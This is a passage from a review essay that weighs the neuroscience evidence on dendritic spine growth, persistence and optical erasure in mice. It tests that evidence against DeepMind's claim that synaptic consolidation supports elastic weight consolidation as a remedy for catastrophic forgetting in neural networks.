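# Synaptic consolidation in the neocortex as a model for preventing forgetting in artificial neural networks

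## Catastrophic forgetting and the argument from the brain

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an earlier task when an artificial neural network trains on a new one. It is a main obstacle to continual learning, the learning of tasks or data in sequence while keeping earlier knowledge. People and other animals do this well, so researchers have often looked to the brain for a remedy. In an influential paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016; published in PNAS in 2017), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues argued that the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, protects the connections that hold a learned skill, and that a network can protect its own connections in a similar way. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks.

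### How a network learns and forgets

An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each connection between units carries a number, its weight, and the weights together determine what output the network gives for an input. Training needs a loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the right answers and small when they are close. The training algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

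θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. This method is called gradient descent, and a typical training run repeats the step thousands of times on small random batches of examples. In *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, Zenke and Laborieux (2024) picture the loss as a landscape with one dimension for every weight, in which learning is a walk down into a valley.

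Each task has its own loss landscape over the same weights. If L¹ is the loss on one task and L² the loss on a later one, a network that must do both needs weights that make L¹ + L² small. But once training moves to the later task, the algorithm has only that task's examples and follows the slope of L² alone. A step that lowers L² may raise L¹, and nothing in the procedure detects the increase.

Split MNIST is the usual illustration of catastrophic forgetting. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The split version divides the ten digits into five pairs and trains a network on each pair in turn, starting with zeros and ones, then twos and threes, without returning to earlier pairs. In Zenke and Laborieux's results, a network classifies almost every zero and one correctly after the first stage. After the second, it has learned twos and threes, but its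 accuracy on zeros and ones has fallen close to the 50% expected from guessing.

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) compared training a network on one pair of digits after another with joint training on all ten digits. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and was trained for 10,000 steps in both cases. Sequential training spent 2,000 steps on each pair, with the digits paired at random, while joint training used batches that mixed all ten. The network then had to identify which of the ten digits each test image showed. Over 20 runs, it averaged 98.17% correct after joint training and 19.89% after sequential training. A pair makes up about a fifth of the test images, so 19.89% is roughly what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits it was trained on.

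How much a network seems to forget depends heavily on the test, and the gap between sequential and joint training narrows when the task is easier. In one variant, the network only had to classify each digit as the first or second member of its pair, using the same two outputs for all five pairs. Sequential training then reached 60.13%, against 98.59% for joint training. (Guessing on the four earlier pairs and a perfect score on the last would give 60%.) In another variant, the testers told the network which pair each image came from, and each pair had its own outputs. Sequential training then reached 84.32%, against 99.67% for joint training.

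Joint training succeeded in every variant, so some setting of the weights handles all ten digits, and lack of capacity cannot explain why sequential training fails to find one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues likewise say that forgetting occurs because the weights that matter for task A change to serve task B, whereas interleaved examples let the algorithm adjust the weights for both tasks at once.

Interleaving prevents forgetting, but it requires keeping the old data and training on them again. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that practitioners in industry tend to periodically retrain whole networks from scratch on all the data, despite the expense. In late 2025, Etter's *The brain as a blueprint* still described catastrophic forgetting as a significant challenge for current networks.

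The term "catastrophic forgetting" is also used for a different failure in an older model of memory, the Hopfield network. In this model, every pair of units is connected, and the network stores patterns of activity and can restore one from a damaged copy. Here the cause of forgetting is limited capacity. A Hopfield network of n units can hold about 0.138n random patterns, and beyond that limit it can't recall any of them. Zenke and Laborieux point out that the two failures need opposite remedies. Letting old patterns fade keeps a Hopfield network below its limit, whereas the networks that learn split MNIST need to stop old tasks from fading.

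### The discovery of the problem

Researchers knew early on that new learning would disturb old learning in artificial neural networks, but they expected the damage to be mild. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes required by a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that the effects do not mostly cancel out.

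*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding one until it answered them all correctly, and then on 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five trials on the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later, only 1% were correct, and by the fifteenth trial the network answered none of the old sums correctly. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990 in networks of several sizes and types.

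Forgetting in networks is called "catastrophic" because it is more abrupt than forgetting in people. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs such as the nonsense syllable "dax" with the adjective "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs fairly gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task closer to this one, it again forgot abruptly.

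French notes that when later researchers measured how long a network took to relearn lost material, it often relearned very quickly. A network that scores zero on an old task may therefore still retain traces of it in its weights, though some forgetting did prove deeper than that. French also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They adjusted no faster the last time than they had the time before. French thinks one reasonable interpretation is that learning the 8-second interval had erased the 40-second one. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them rapidly. The brain may therefore not be completely immune to catastrophic forgetting, and these rats, like networks, did better with interleaved training.

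Any remedy has to deal with the stability-plasticity dilemma, an idea associated with Stephen Grossberg. A memory system must be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep the old, and what helps one tends to harm the other. Setting the step size η to zero after the first task would prevent all forgetting, but also all further learning. Training a separate network for each task would also prevent forgetting, but the tasks could then share nothing. French attributes the forgetting to the same single set of shared weights that lets these networks generalise so well.

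### Synapses, spines and two kinds of consolidation

Brains face the same dilemma, with synapses in place of weights. A synapse is the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical across a narrow gap onto one of the receiving cell's input branches, called dendrites. A signal at an excitatory synapse makes the receiving cell more likely to fire. Most excitatory synapses in the neocortex sit on dendritic spines, which are small protrusions from the dendrite, and few spines lack a synapse. *Effects of sleep and waking on the synaptic ultrastructure* cites a full reconstruction of 144 spines in mouse cortex, in which only 3.6% had no synapse.

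Activity can cause a lasting increase in a synapse's strength, called potentiation, or a lasting decrease, called depression. The head of a dendritic spine tends to swell with potentiation and shrink with depression. *Structural synaptic plasticity across sleep and wake* describes the volume of the spine head as among the best anatomical markers of synaptic strength. Spines average only about 0.1 cubic micrometres in volume, according to *Mechanical Principles Governing the Shapes of Dendritic Spines*, but researchers can find the same one with a microscope in a living animal on different days. They can then use its size as a proxy for synaptic strength, which they haven't measured directly.

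The comparison between brains and networks treats a weight as the counterpart of a synapse's strength. But a weight is a single number, while a biological synapse is a chemical system with internal states, some of which affect how readily its strength will change in future. A change in that readiness is called metaplasticity, and it can occur while the strength stays the same.

Consolidation is the process by which a new memory becomes durable over time. *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, DeepMind's 13 March 2017 post about its paper, distinguishes two kinds. It describes systems consolidation as the imprinting of memories from the quick-learning parts of the brain into the slow-learning parts. The standard example is a transfer from the hippocampus to the neocortex, which researchers think relies on replay, the reactivation of earlier patterns of activity. Synaptic consolidation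 happens inside the synapse, through processes that make a change in its strength last.

Each kind of consolidation suggests a different way to reduce forgetting in artificial networks. Systems consolidation points to replay, which mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into new training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the stored material would have to grow in proportion. They turned instead to synaptic consolidation as a possible way to protect old tasks without keeping their data.

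### The argument in five claims

The introduction to the DeepMind paper makes its biological case in a few sentences. Taken apart, the case consists of five claims:

1. When a mouse learns a new skill, some of its excitatory synapses grow stronger, and their spines enlarge.
2. The enlarged spines persist while the animal learns other tasks, which accounts for its still having the skill months later.
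3. Erasing those spines removes the skill.
4. The neocortex therefore avoids catastrophic forgetting by making the synapses that hold a particular skill less plastic.
5. An artificial network can keep its earlier tasks by doing the same with its weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite a 2009 imaging study by Guang Yang, Feng Pan and Wen-Biao Gan for the growth and persistence of spines. They cite two 2015 papers on erasure, one by Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues and one by Joseph Cichon and Gan. They base the inference about protection on these three studies and on mathematical models of memory in synapses. They support the last claim with their own experiments on handwritten digits and Atari games.

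These claims need different kinds of evidence. To show that learning enlarges spines, experimenters have to image the same spines before and after training and compare them with spines in untrained animals. To show that the enlargement lasts, they have to find those spines again weeks or months later, after the animal has learned something else. To support the claim about erasure, they have to disturb the enlarged spines and, as a control, show that the skill survives when they disturb other spines.

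Protection is hard to establish. A spine might outlast new learning because some process has made it resistant to change, or merely because the new learning never acted on it. Spine size alone cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers must measure how readily the synapse changes when plasticity is induced. The claim that protecting weights prevents forgetting in artificial networks can be tested without animals, by checking whether networks with protected weights can still perform their old tasks. It could be true even if the neocortex worked quite differently.

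The paper states its claim about the brain more confidently as it goes on. The introduction says that the mammalian brain "may" avoid forgetting by protecting knowledge, and that the findings "suggest" it relies on synaptic consolidation. The section on the algorithm opens with no such hedge, stating that "In brains, synaptic consolidation enables continual learning". Later papers have repeated the argument. *Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices*, a review of low-power hardware, argues from much the same spine studies to the same family of models, though it also hedges, saying only that the brain "seems" to combat forgetting in this way.

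### The order of events

The theory came before the experiments on mice, so it did not grow out of them. The earliest model that Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite is the cascade model, in which each synapse has a series of hidden states that make its strength progressively harder to change. Fusi, Drew and Abbott published it in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories* in February 2005, four years before the first of the spine studies.

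Fusi and colleagues had other reasons for their model. Psychologists had found that human forgetting slows over time more than exponential decay would predict. Physiologists had found that ongoing activity can reverse potentiation, the strengthening of a synapse. Biochemists had described cascades of reactions behind synaptic change. And a calculation had shown that synapses which only switch between weak and strong cannot make a memory both vivid at first and long-lasting. Fusi and colleagues modelled the recognition of unremarkable everyday experiences rather than a practised skill like a mouse's, and they treated every memory alike, without protecting any particular task.

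The experiments on spines followed between 2009 and 2015. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Fusi generalised the cascade idea to synapses with continuously varying internal states, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues cited both models alongside the mouse studies as joint support for a single conclusion. The cascade model was more than a decade old by then and was developed without the spine data, so it would pass a real test if enlarged spines behave as it predicts. But that test requires evidence about how easily those spines change, and citing the two literatures together does not supply it.

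## What imaging shows about dendritic spines after learning

Imaging in living mice provides good evidence that learning adds and removes dendritic spines in the relevant part of the neocortex, and that some of the new spines last for months. The evidence that existing spines enlarge comes mostly from studies other than the one Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite for it.

### Imaging the same dendrite repeatedly

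Two-photon microscopy makes these experiments possible. A laser sends infrared light into the brain, and a fluorescent molecule glows only if it absorbs two photons at almost the same moment, which rarely happens outside the laser's focus. Moving the focus through the tissue therefore gives sharp images of structures below the surface. The mice produce a fluorescent protein in only a few cortical neurons, so single dendrites stand out against a dark background. Most early studies imaged layer 5 pyramidal cells, large neurons that send signals out of the neocortex. The microscope reached only the upper ends of their dendrites, within about 0.2 millimetres of the brain's surface.

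Experimenters image a dendrite, then use the pattern of blood vessels to find and image it again days or months later. They compare the two images and classify each spine as stable, new or lost. The rate of spine formation is the number of new spines as a percentage of the spines in the first image.

Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, thinned the skull to about 20 micrometres instead of opening it, which limited them to four imaging sessions per mouse. They treated a spine as a different one if it lay more than 0.7 micrometres from the expected position. Whoever counted the spines did not know the animal's age or the order of the images. Such counts record only whether a spine is present, so experimenters must also measure its brightness or head width to learn whether it has grown.

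### New spines after rotarod training

Yang and colleagues trained mice on a rotarod, a rod that spins faster and faster until the animal falls off. The speed rose from 0 to 100 revolutions per minute over three minutes, and each mouse had 20 attempts a day. Two days of training produced extra new spines in the forelimb area of the motor cortex, equal to about 5 to 7% of the existing spines. The increase occurred in both one-month-old and adult mice.

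Exercise alone did not produce the increase. Mice that ran similar distances on a rod turning steadily at 15 revolutions per minute formed no extra spines. The trained mice also formed no extra spines in the barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers. After two days of training, mice that switched to running backwards formed new spines faster than mice that stopped training, but mice that continued the same training did not. The burst of new spines seems to accompany learning a movement rather than repeating it.

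More than 75% of these spines disappeared within the next two weeks, although a larger share survived when training continued for 4 to 14 days. Mice that still had more of the first two days' new spines on day 7 also stayed on the rod at higher speeds that day (r = 0.93). The total number of new spines that had accumulated by day 7 was almost unrelated to performance (r = −0.13).

Performance correlated just as strongly with the loss of older spines over the same week (r = 0.94). Learning therefore involved removing old connections as well as keeping new ones. This does not fit well with the simple idea that the neocortex learns by adding new connections and protecting existing ones, though the lost spines may have held nothing useful.

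Yang and colleagues also tested how long the skill lasted. They trained mice for a week from the age of 30 days and tested them again at four months, when about 30% of the spines present in the area at 30 days had gone. The mice still performed better than untrained animals of the same age. Two more days of the same training caused no significant rise in spine formation, whereas running backwards did. So a mouse can keep a skill despite this loss, but the test did not identify which spines the skill depended on.

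### How long new spines last

Yang and colleagues refer to "lifelong memories" in their paper's title, but they have little direct evidence that spines last a lifetime. Of 42 spines that formed in the motor cortex during two days of training, two were still present three months later. In the barrel cortex, two of 50 new spines were present after five months. These proportions, 4 to 5%, are very uncertain because so few spines survived. A 95% confidence interval for two out of 42 is about 0.6% to 16%.

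To estimate survival over a whole life, Yang and colleagues fitted a curve. They measured how many spines were absent from a first image but present in a later one, at intervals of up to about 18 months. This number depends on how fast spines form and how long they survive. The best fit had three groups of spines, so that the fraction surviving to time t is

S(t) = a₁e^(−t/τ₁) + a₂e^(−t/τ₂) + a₃e^(−t/τ₃)

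New spines fell into three groups, with estimated average lifetimes of about 1.5 days, 1 to 2 months, and 73 to 80 months. Only about 0.8% of new spines belonged to the longest-lived group.

A rough calculation gives the size of the permanent trace. If learning adds 5 to 7% new spines and 0.8% of those are long-lived, the long-lived additions make up 0.04 to 0.06% of all spines. Yang and colleagues assume that a mouse lives about 36 months, during which roughly 60% of spines with an average lifetime of 73 to 80 months would survive. That leaves 0.02 to 0.04% of all spines. Their own, more detailed calculation gives about 0.04%. They point out that this would still be about two million spines, which they consider enough to affect behaviour.

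This estimate is largely an extrapolation. A lifetime of 73 to 80 months is about twice as long as a mouse lives, so nobody could observe it directly. It comes from the slope of a nearly flat curve, based on 57 animals that were mostly imaged only twice. The measurements came from the barrel cortex of mice in ordinary or enriched cages, not from the motor cortex of trained mice. Yang and colleagues applied the result to the motor cortex because new spines formed and survived at similar rates in both areas over shorter periods.

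The four spines that survived for months are also inconclusive evidence. A spine from a group with an average lifetime of two months has about a 22% chance of lasting three months, so some of the four could have come from the middle group.

The evidence for stability is much stronger for existing spines than for new ones. In adult mice, 83 to 86% of existing spines in the barrel cortex survived for five months. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed that lifelong memory depends on a very small number of new spines and a large number of old ones that formed early in life and were never pruned. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' summary mentions only spines that change when a mouse learns a skill.

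### Learning a second skill

*Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2009) reported a similar experiment in the same issue of *Nature*. The researchers trained mice to reach through a slit for a single seed. Within an hour of the first session, 10.6% of spines on the imaged dendrites were new, compared with 4.7% in untrained mice. Mice that reached for a seed placed too far away showed no increase, and neither did five mice that kept trying but never learned. The number of spines returned to normal by day 16, as older spines disappeared faster than usual.

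Training also helped the new spines survive. Of the spines that formed in the first four days, 42.3% were still present on day 120 in mice that had trained for 16 days, compared with 13.5% in untrained mice. The 42.3% survival rate is far above the roughly 5% that Yang and colleagues found after three months. Longer training probably explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues also identified new spines after four days instead of two, when more of the short-lived ones would already have disappeared.

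Their experiment comes closest to testing whether spines formed during learning persist when an animal learns something else. They trained young mice to reach for seeds, left the mice in their cages for four months, and then taught them to handle thin strands of pasta. The second task caused new spines to form and others to disappear, but 95.6% of the spines that had formed during the first task and lasted into adulthood survived it.

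This is good evidence that learned spines persist, but weak evidence that they are protected. Ordinary spines are also very stable over short periods. In the same study, 94.9% of older spines in untrained adolescent mice survived for four days. The learned spines that had lasted four months therefore seem to have survived training on the new task about as well as ordinary spines survive without training. Showing that they are specially protected would require comparing them with other spines of similar age and size that the new learning also affected.

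Xu and colleagues suggest instead that the brain stores different skills in different sets of synapses. If so, the old spines may have survived because the second task hardly involved them. Elastic weight consolidation addresses a different situation, in which old and new tasks share the same weights.

### Spines that remain while their size changes

A spine can also persist without keeping its strength. In *Experience leaves a lasting structural trace in cortical circuits* (2009), Hofer, Mrsic-Flogel and colleagues closed one eye of adult mice for eight days, which makes neurons that normally respond to both eyes shift towards the open one. In the part of the visual cortex that serves both eyes, closure doubled the rate of spine formation on layer 5 cells and raised spine density by about 8%. Spine turnover did not change in areas that receive signals only from the closed eye.

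When Hofer and colleagues reopened the eye, the neurons' responses returned fully to normal, but many of the new spines stayed. Closing the same eye again two to three weeks later shifted responses more than three days of closure had the first time, but did not produce another burst of new spines. The extra spines from the first closure may have made the second adaptation easier.

Hofer and colleagues also measured the size of 34 of these persistent spines by their brightness. The spines grew during the first closure, shrank after the eye reopened, and grew again during the second closure. Persistent new spines in control mice grew and then stayed large. Counting alone would have shown stable spines in both groups, although the connections in the first group had apparently weakened and strengthened again. In an artificial network, the equivalent would be a weight that changes freely while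 its connection stays in place. That might speed up relearning, like the traces French described in networks that had forgotten a task, but it would not preserve performance in the meantime.

The results also depend on age. In *Monocular deprivation induces dendritic spine elimination in the developing mouse visual cortex*, Zhou, Lai and Gan (2017) found that closing one eye of four-week-old mice increased spine loss and reduced average spine size.

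### Checking the claims about enlargement and persistence

Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues for the claim that spines enlarge with learning. The claim may well be true, but the cited paper does not show it. Yang and colleagues counted spines that appeared and disappeared, and reported no volumes. Their methods section states that "No subtypes of spines were separated", so they did not sort spines by shape or size.

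Better evidence comes from *Cortical Synaptic AMPA Receptor Plasticity during Motor Learning* (Roth, Cudmore and colleagues, 2020). AMPA receptors are the proteins that carry most fast excitatory signals into a neuron, and adding them to a synapse makes it stronger. Roth and colleagues tagged GluA1, one part of the receptor, with a fluorescent marker that glows when the receptor is on the cell's surface. They then imaged the same spines daily over eight days as mice learned to reach for food pellets.

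The average amount of GluA1 in spines rose as the mice improved, and the spines grew slightly larger. Mice that improved faster also tended to gain more receptors. In trained and untrained mice alike, some spines gained receptors, some lost them and others stayed about the same, but training shifted the balance towards gains. Roth and colleagues cite the 2015 study by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues for the enlargement of existing spines, and they cite Yang and colleagues only for the formation and loss of spines.

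Counting spines can miss changes that matter for learning. Suresh and Dunaevsky (2023), in *Impaired AMPARs Translocation into Dendritic Spines with Motor Skill Learning*, compared normal mice with mice that lack the gene *Fmr1*, a model of fragile X syndrome. The mutant mice learned a reaching task poorly but formed new spines at the normal rate in response to training. They lacked the gradual build-up of GluA2, a part of the AMPA receptor, that occurred in the stable spines of normal mice and lasted beyond the end of training.

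These methods also have limits. Roth and colleagues had to make neurons produce extra, tagged receptors, although they found no significant effect on the synapses' basic electrical properties. Graves, Roth and colleagues later bred mice whose own receptors carry the tag (*Visualizing synaptic plasticity in vivo by large-scale imaging of endogenous AMPA receptors*, 2021). *Net decrease in spine-surface GluA1-containing AMPA receptors after post-learning sleep* (2021) reports that receptor levels in the motor cortex also change with sleep, so the time of imaging can affect the result.

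Kirkpatrick and colleagues again cite Yang and colleagues for the claim that enlarged spines persist through later learning, but that study supports only parts of the claim. Yang and colleagues found that a few new spines lasted for months and that mice kept the skill. They also taught previously trained mice to run backwards, but did not report whether the spines from the first task survived this. Xu and colleagues did report that spines survived a second task, and would have been the better citation. However, their figure is for the presence of new spines, not the size of enlarged ones.

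Roth and colleagues came closer to measuring lasting strength. They retested some of the mice a week after training, and the mice could still perform the task. Spines that had gained GluA1 during training still had more of it. But the mice had not learned another skill in between, and a week is much shorter than several months. None of these studies tracked the strength of the same enlarged spines while the animals learned a second task, which is the evidence needed to support the claim.

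### Newer imaging

Recent studies have recorded the activity of spines as well as their structure, which helps explain why some spines last. Hedrick, Wright and Komiyama (2024), in *Local and global predictors of synapse elimination during motor learning*, used a fluorescent sensor for glutamate, the chemical that excitatory synapses release. In 24 mice learning to press a lever for water, they compared 252 spines that disappeared with 2,671 that stayed. They studied cells in layer 2/3 of the motor cortex, nearer the surface than the layer 5 cells in the earlier studies.

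The spines that disappeared were smaller on average, which supports the idea that strong synapses last longer. But they received signals slightly more often than the stable spines, and were about as likely to be active during movement. Hedrick and colleagues found more movement-related spines close to a lost spine than chance would predict. The lost spines were less often active at the same time as their neighbours, and their activity tended to come later relative to the neuron's own output. Small stable spines did not show the same lack of coordination, so size alone cannot explain the pattern. A spine's survival seems to depend partly on how well its input fits with the inputs around it.

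The importance values in elastic weight consolidation measure how sensitive the network's outputs on an old task are to each weight, but Hedrick and colleagues did not measure how much removing a spine would harm the mouse's performance. A spine could be well coordinated with its neighbours without being important for a particular skill.

Learning also changes connections that leave the neocortex. Sheng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Remodelling of corticostriatal axonal boutons during motor learning*, imaged boutons, the swellings on a neuron's output fibre where it releases its signal. These boutons belonged to motor cortex neurons that connect to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in movement. In mice learning to push a lever, bouton formation rose on day 4 and loss rose on day 6. New boutons were more likely to survive in trained than in untrained mice, much as Xu and colleagues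 had found for spines.

Yet boutons that remained in place often changed what they responded to, so imaging the same bouton on two days does not show that it carries the same information. Sheng and colleagues classified boutons by whether they responded to rewarded pushes, unrewarded pushes, both or neither. Only about 35% kept the same type of response from early to late training, though responses became more stable once performance had levelled off.

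Some learning removes spines overall. In fear conditioning, a mouse learns that a tone predicts a shock, and in extinction it hears the tone repeatedly without the shock. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, studied the frontal association cortex, where earlier experiments had found that conditioning eliminates spines and extinction forms new ones. They confirmed that spines formed after extinction tend to appear close to where conditioning had removed others. They also describe earlier work that found the reverse in the auditory cortex, where conditioning formed spines and extinction preferentially removed the new ones.

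The relation between learning and spine growth thus varies across the neocortex. The auditory cortex findings also show that later learning can remove spines that formed during earlier learning. However, the later learning in this case was extinction, which revises what the animal knows about the same tone. This differs from learning an unrelated task, and a useful memory system should allow such revisions.

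### What correlation cannot show

The strong correlations in these studies have several possible explanations. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, mice that made more successful reaches in the first session formed more spines (r² = 0.77), but they also received more rewards. The control group, which reached for a distant seed, accounted for the effect of movement but not of success. Roth and colleagues suggest that chemicals such as dopamine, which the brain releases with reward and arousal, could strengthen synapses across the cortex, including some that have little to do with the skill.

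Roth and colleagues were surprised to find that GluA1 in spines rose in the visual cortex as well as in the motor cortex when mice learned to reach for a pellet. Mice trained in the dark learned just as well but showed a smaller rise in the visual cortex. When the researchers briefly silenced the visual cortex, mice trained in the light could hardly retrieve a pellet, but mice trained in the dark reached as well as before. So in the dark-trained mice, synapses had grown stronger during learning in an area that the skill did not need.

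Spine changes in the motor cortex during learning may not store the finished skill. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* (Kogan, Lu and Zuo, 2023) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever twice with a set interval between presses. Rats could not learn the sequence if their motor cortex had been destroyed beforehand, but they could still perform it if the motor cortex was destroyed after training. Spines in that area might therefore change, and correlate with success, because the area helps other parts of the brain learn the skill. This cannot be true of every task, because Roth and colleagues' mice needed the motor cortex to perform their reach, which stopped midway when the area was silenced.

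To infer cause from correlational data, Li and colleagues used each spine's response to the tone before conditioning as an instrumental variable, a quantity that is supposed to affect the outcome only through the cause under study. They concluded that a spine's own response to the tone after conditioning protected it from elimination, while strong responses in neighbouring spines made its loss more likely. But the method works only if the earlier response has no other connection with survival. Spine size could connect the two, since Hedrick and colleagues found that smaller spines were both more active and more likely to disappear.

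Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues took a more direct route and used light to shrink the spines themselves.

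## Experiments that shrink learned spines and remove a skill

*Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues, 2015) describes a protein that gathers in recently strengthened spines and shrinks them under blue light. Mice that had just learned to stay on a rotarod performed worse after exposure to the light. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on this experiment when they claim that erasing learned spines removes a skill. The experiment is good evidence that a skill learned within the past day or so depends on such spines, but it did not test skills learned months earlier.

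### How the protein finds and shrinks spines

The working part of the AS-PaRac1 protein is Rac1, a signalling molecule that affects a spine's shape by regulating the actin filaments inside it. The researchers took a permanently active form of Rac1 and covered the surface through which it acts on other molecules with a light-sensitive piece of plant protein. Blue light makes part of this cover unwind, which frees Rac1 to act.

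Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi (2017), in *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, explain how the protein AS-PaRac1 reaches the right spines. A virus carries its gene into neurons, along with control sequences that switch the gene on when the neuron's synapses are active. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA, the template for making protein. A sequence from the gene *Arc* directs this RNA to the stretches of dendrite that are receiving signals, and the cell makes the protein there.

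Individual spines then capture AS-PaRac1, which contains part of PSD-95, a structural protein in the dense patch that faces the incoming signal. This patch grows quickly when a spine potentiates, and while growing it captures PSD-95 far more efficiently than the patch in a small or stable spine. AS-PaRac1 probably also lasts longer there, because the patch seems to hide the site that would mark it for breakdown. A fluorescent component makes the labelled spines visible under the microscope.

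The researchers checked the method in slices of hippocampus. When they strengthened a single spine by releasing glutamate onto it, AS-PaRac1 accumulated there. Blue light shrank labelled spines but did not change the size of unlabelled spines right beside them.

### The loss of the rotarod skill

In the motor cortex of trained mice, the spine changes were concentrated in a minority of neurons. Hoshiba and colleagues report that 14.7% of spines were remodelled in 16.4% of layer 2/3 neurons, and 5.0% of spines in 22.6% of layer 5 neurons. If all neurons carry similar numbers of spines and the remaining neurons changed little, about 2.4% of all spines were remodelled in layer 2/3 and 1.1% in layer 5. The University of North Carolina's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*, a summary from one of the two universities involved, reports about 100 labelled spines per affected neuron.

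In the University of Tokyo's *Labeling and erasing synaptic memory traces in the brain*, Haruo Kasai, one of the senior researchers, inferred from this pattern that each memory is recorded in a specific, strongly connected circuit. The labels alone cannot establish this, because they mark only the receiving side of each synapse and do not identify the neurons sending the signals.

To test the skill, the researchers gave one group of mice AS-PaRac1 and a red fluorescent protein, and gave a control group only the red protein. Both groups improved on the rotarod with training. After blue light, performance fell in the AS-PaRac1 group but not in the controls, so the light alone did not cause the loss. The mice that had improved most also lost most, which fits the idea that the light removed what training had added. (A mouse that had gained little also had little to lose.)

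These controls had no light-activated Rac1, so the comparison does not rule out a general disturbance of the motor cortex. In a second control, which addresses this problem better, the researchers used the same method to shrink spines that a different motor task had potentiated in the same region. Rotarod performance did not decline, so the damage depended on which spines shrank.

Imaging also suggested that the two tasks used largely different spines. In one experiment, mice spent two days training on the rotarod and then two days on a beam task, which also uses the hindlimbs. More than half of the spines potentiated by beam training had not been potentiated by rotarod training. The neurons involved in the two tasks overlapped more than the spines did, so two skills can apparently use the same neuron but different synapses.

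A sizeable minority of the beam spines had also been labelled during rotarod training. These spines are the most relevant to Kirkpatrick and colleagues' argument, since protection matters most where two tasks depend on the same synapse. If the label on day four reflected fresh potentiation rather than label left over from rotarod training, these spines were still plastic enough to respond to the new task, though this would not show whether they had become harder to weaken.

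Another group of mice trained on the rotarod, had their labelled spines shrunk, and then trained again. Retraining potentiated many of the same spines. "Erasure" therefore overstates the effect, because at least some of the connections had survived the shrinking, and either the signals reaching them or some other trace of the first training led retraining to strengthen them again.

### Why the light worked for only a day

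The light disrupted the skill when the researchers applied it immediately after training or one day later, but not two days later, as Costa, Dines and Lamprecht (2020) note in *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*. The skill may no longer have depended on the potentiated spines by then. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the spines labelled one day after training are mostly those that learning strengthened, whereas those labelled after two days have potentiated spontaneously. Light applied after two days would then shrink spines that learning had not strengthened.

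If this explanation is right, the failure on the second day is not evidence against storage in spines. But the method then cannot test an old memory, because the label no longer marks the spines that might hold it. A direct test would need a label that stayed on the same spines for months, so that experimenters could shrink them long after training.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues combine this result with Yang and colleagues' finding that some new spines last for months, but the two studies followed different spines. Most of the new spines in Yang and colleagues' mice soon disappeared. Many of those that AS-PaRac1 labelled may also have been short-lived, even if they were essential on the first day.

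The 2015 paper's abstract rightly claims only that a "newly acquired motor skill" depends on the potentiated spines. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' summary leaves out that the skill was newly acquired, which makes the experiment look like evidence about lasting memory.

### Rac1 can also make spines grow

The experiment depends on light-activated Rac1 shrinking spines, but Rac1 does not always have this effect. Costa and colleagues review studies in which permanently active Rac1 made spines smaller but more numerous, and another study in which it produced synapses with large heads. They suggest that the result depends on where the neurons are, when Rac1 becomes active and how the experimenters activate it.

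Saneyoshi, Suematsu and Hayashi (2025), in *Transient Photoactivation of Rac1 Induces Persistent Structural LTP Independent of CaMKII*, found that activating Rac1 enlarged spines rather than shrinking them. They put light-activated Rac1 into neurons in hippocampal slices from young rats and aimed 20 half-millisecond laser pulses at a single spine. The spine grew quickly and stayed enlarged throughout the 30-minute recording. Neighbouring spines did not change, and a version of the protein that could not respond to light had no effect.

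The light-sensitive cover closes again within about a minute, and labelled Rac1 drifted out of the spine with a time constant of less than two minutes. A short burst of Rac1 activity therefore seems to start a process that keeps the spine large after the burst ends. Drugs that blocked Rac1 or Pak1, the next molecule in the pathway, prevented the growth.

Saneyoshi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the pattern of activation. The 2015 experiment used 150-millisecond pulses once a second for an hour, a total of nine minutes of light. Their own pulses totalled a hundredth of a second. They also activated one spine at a time, whereas the earlier light covered a wide area of cortex. They suggest that widespread activation could affect RhoA, a related signalling molecule, or cause a whole stretch of dendrite to adjust its synapses. Differences between brain regions may also contribute.

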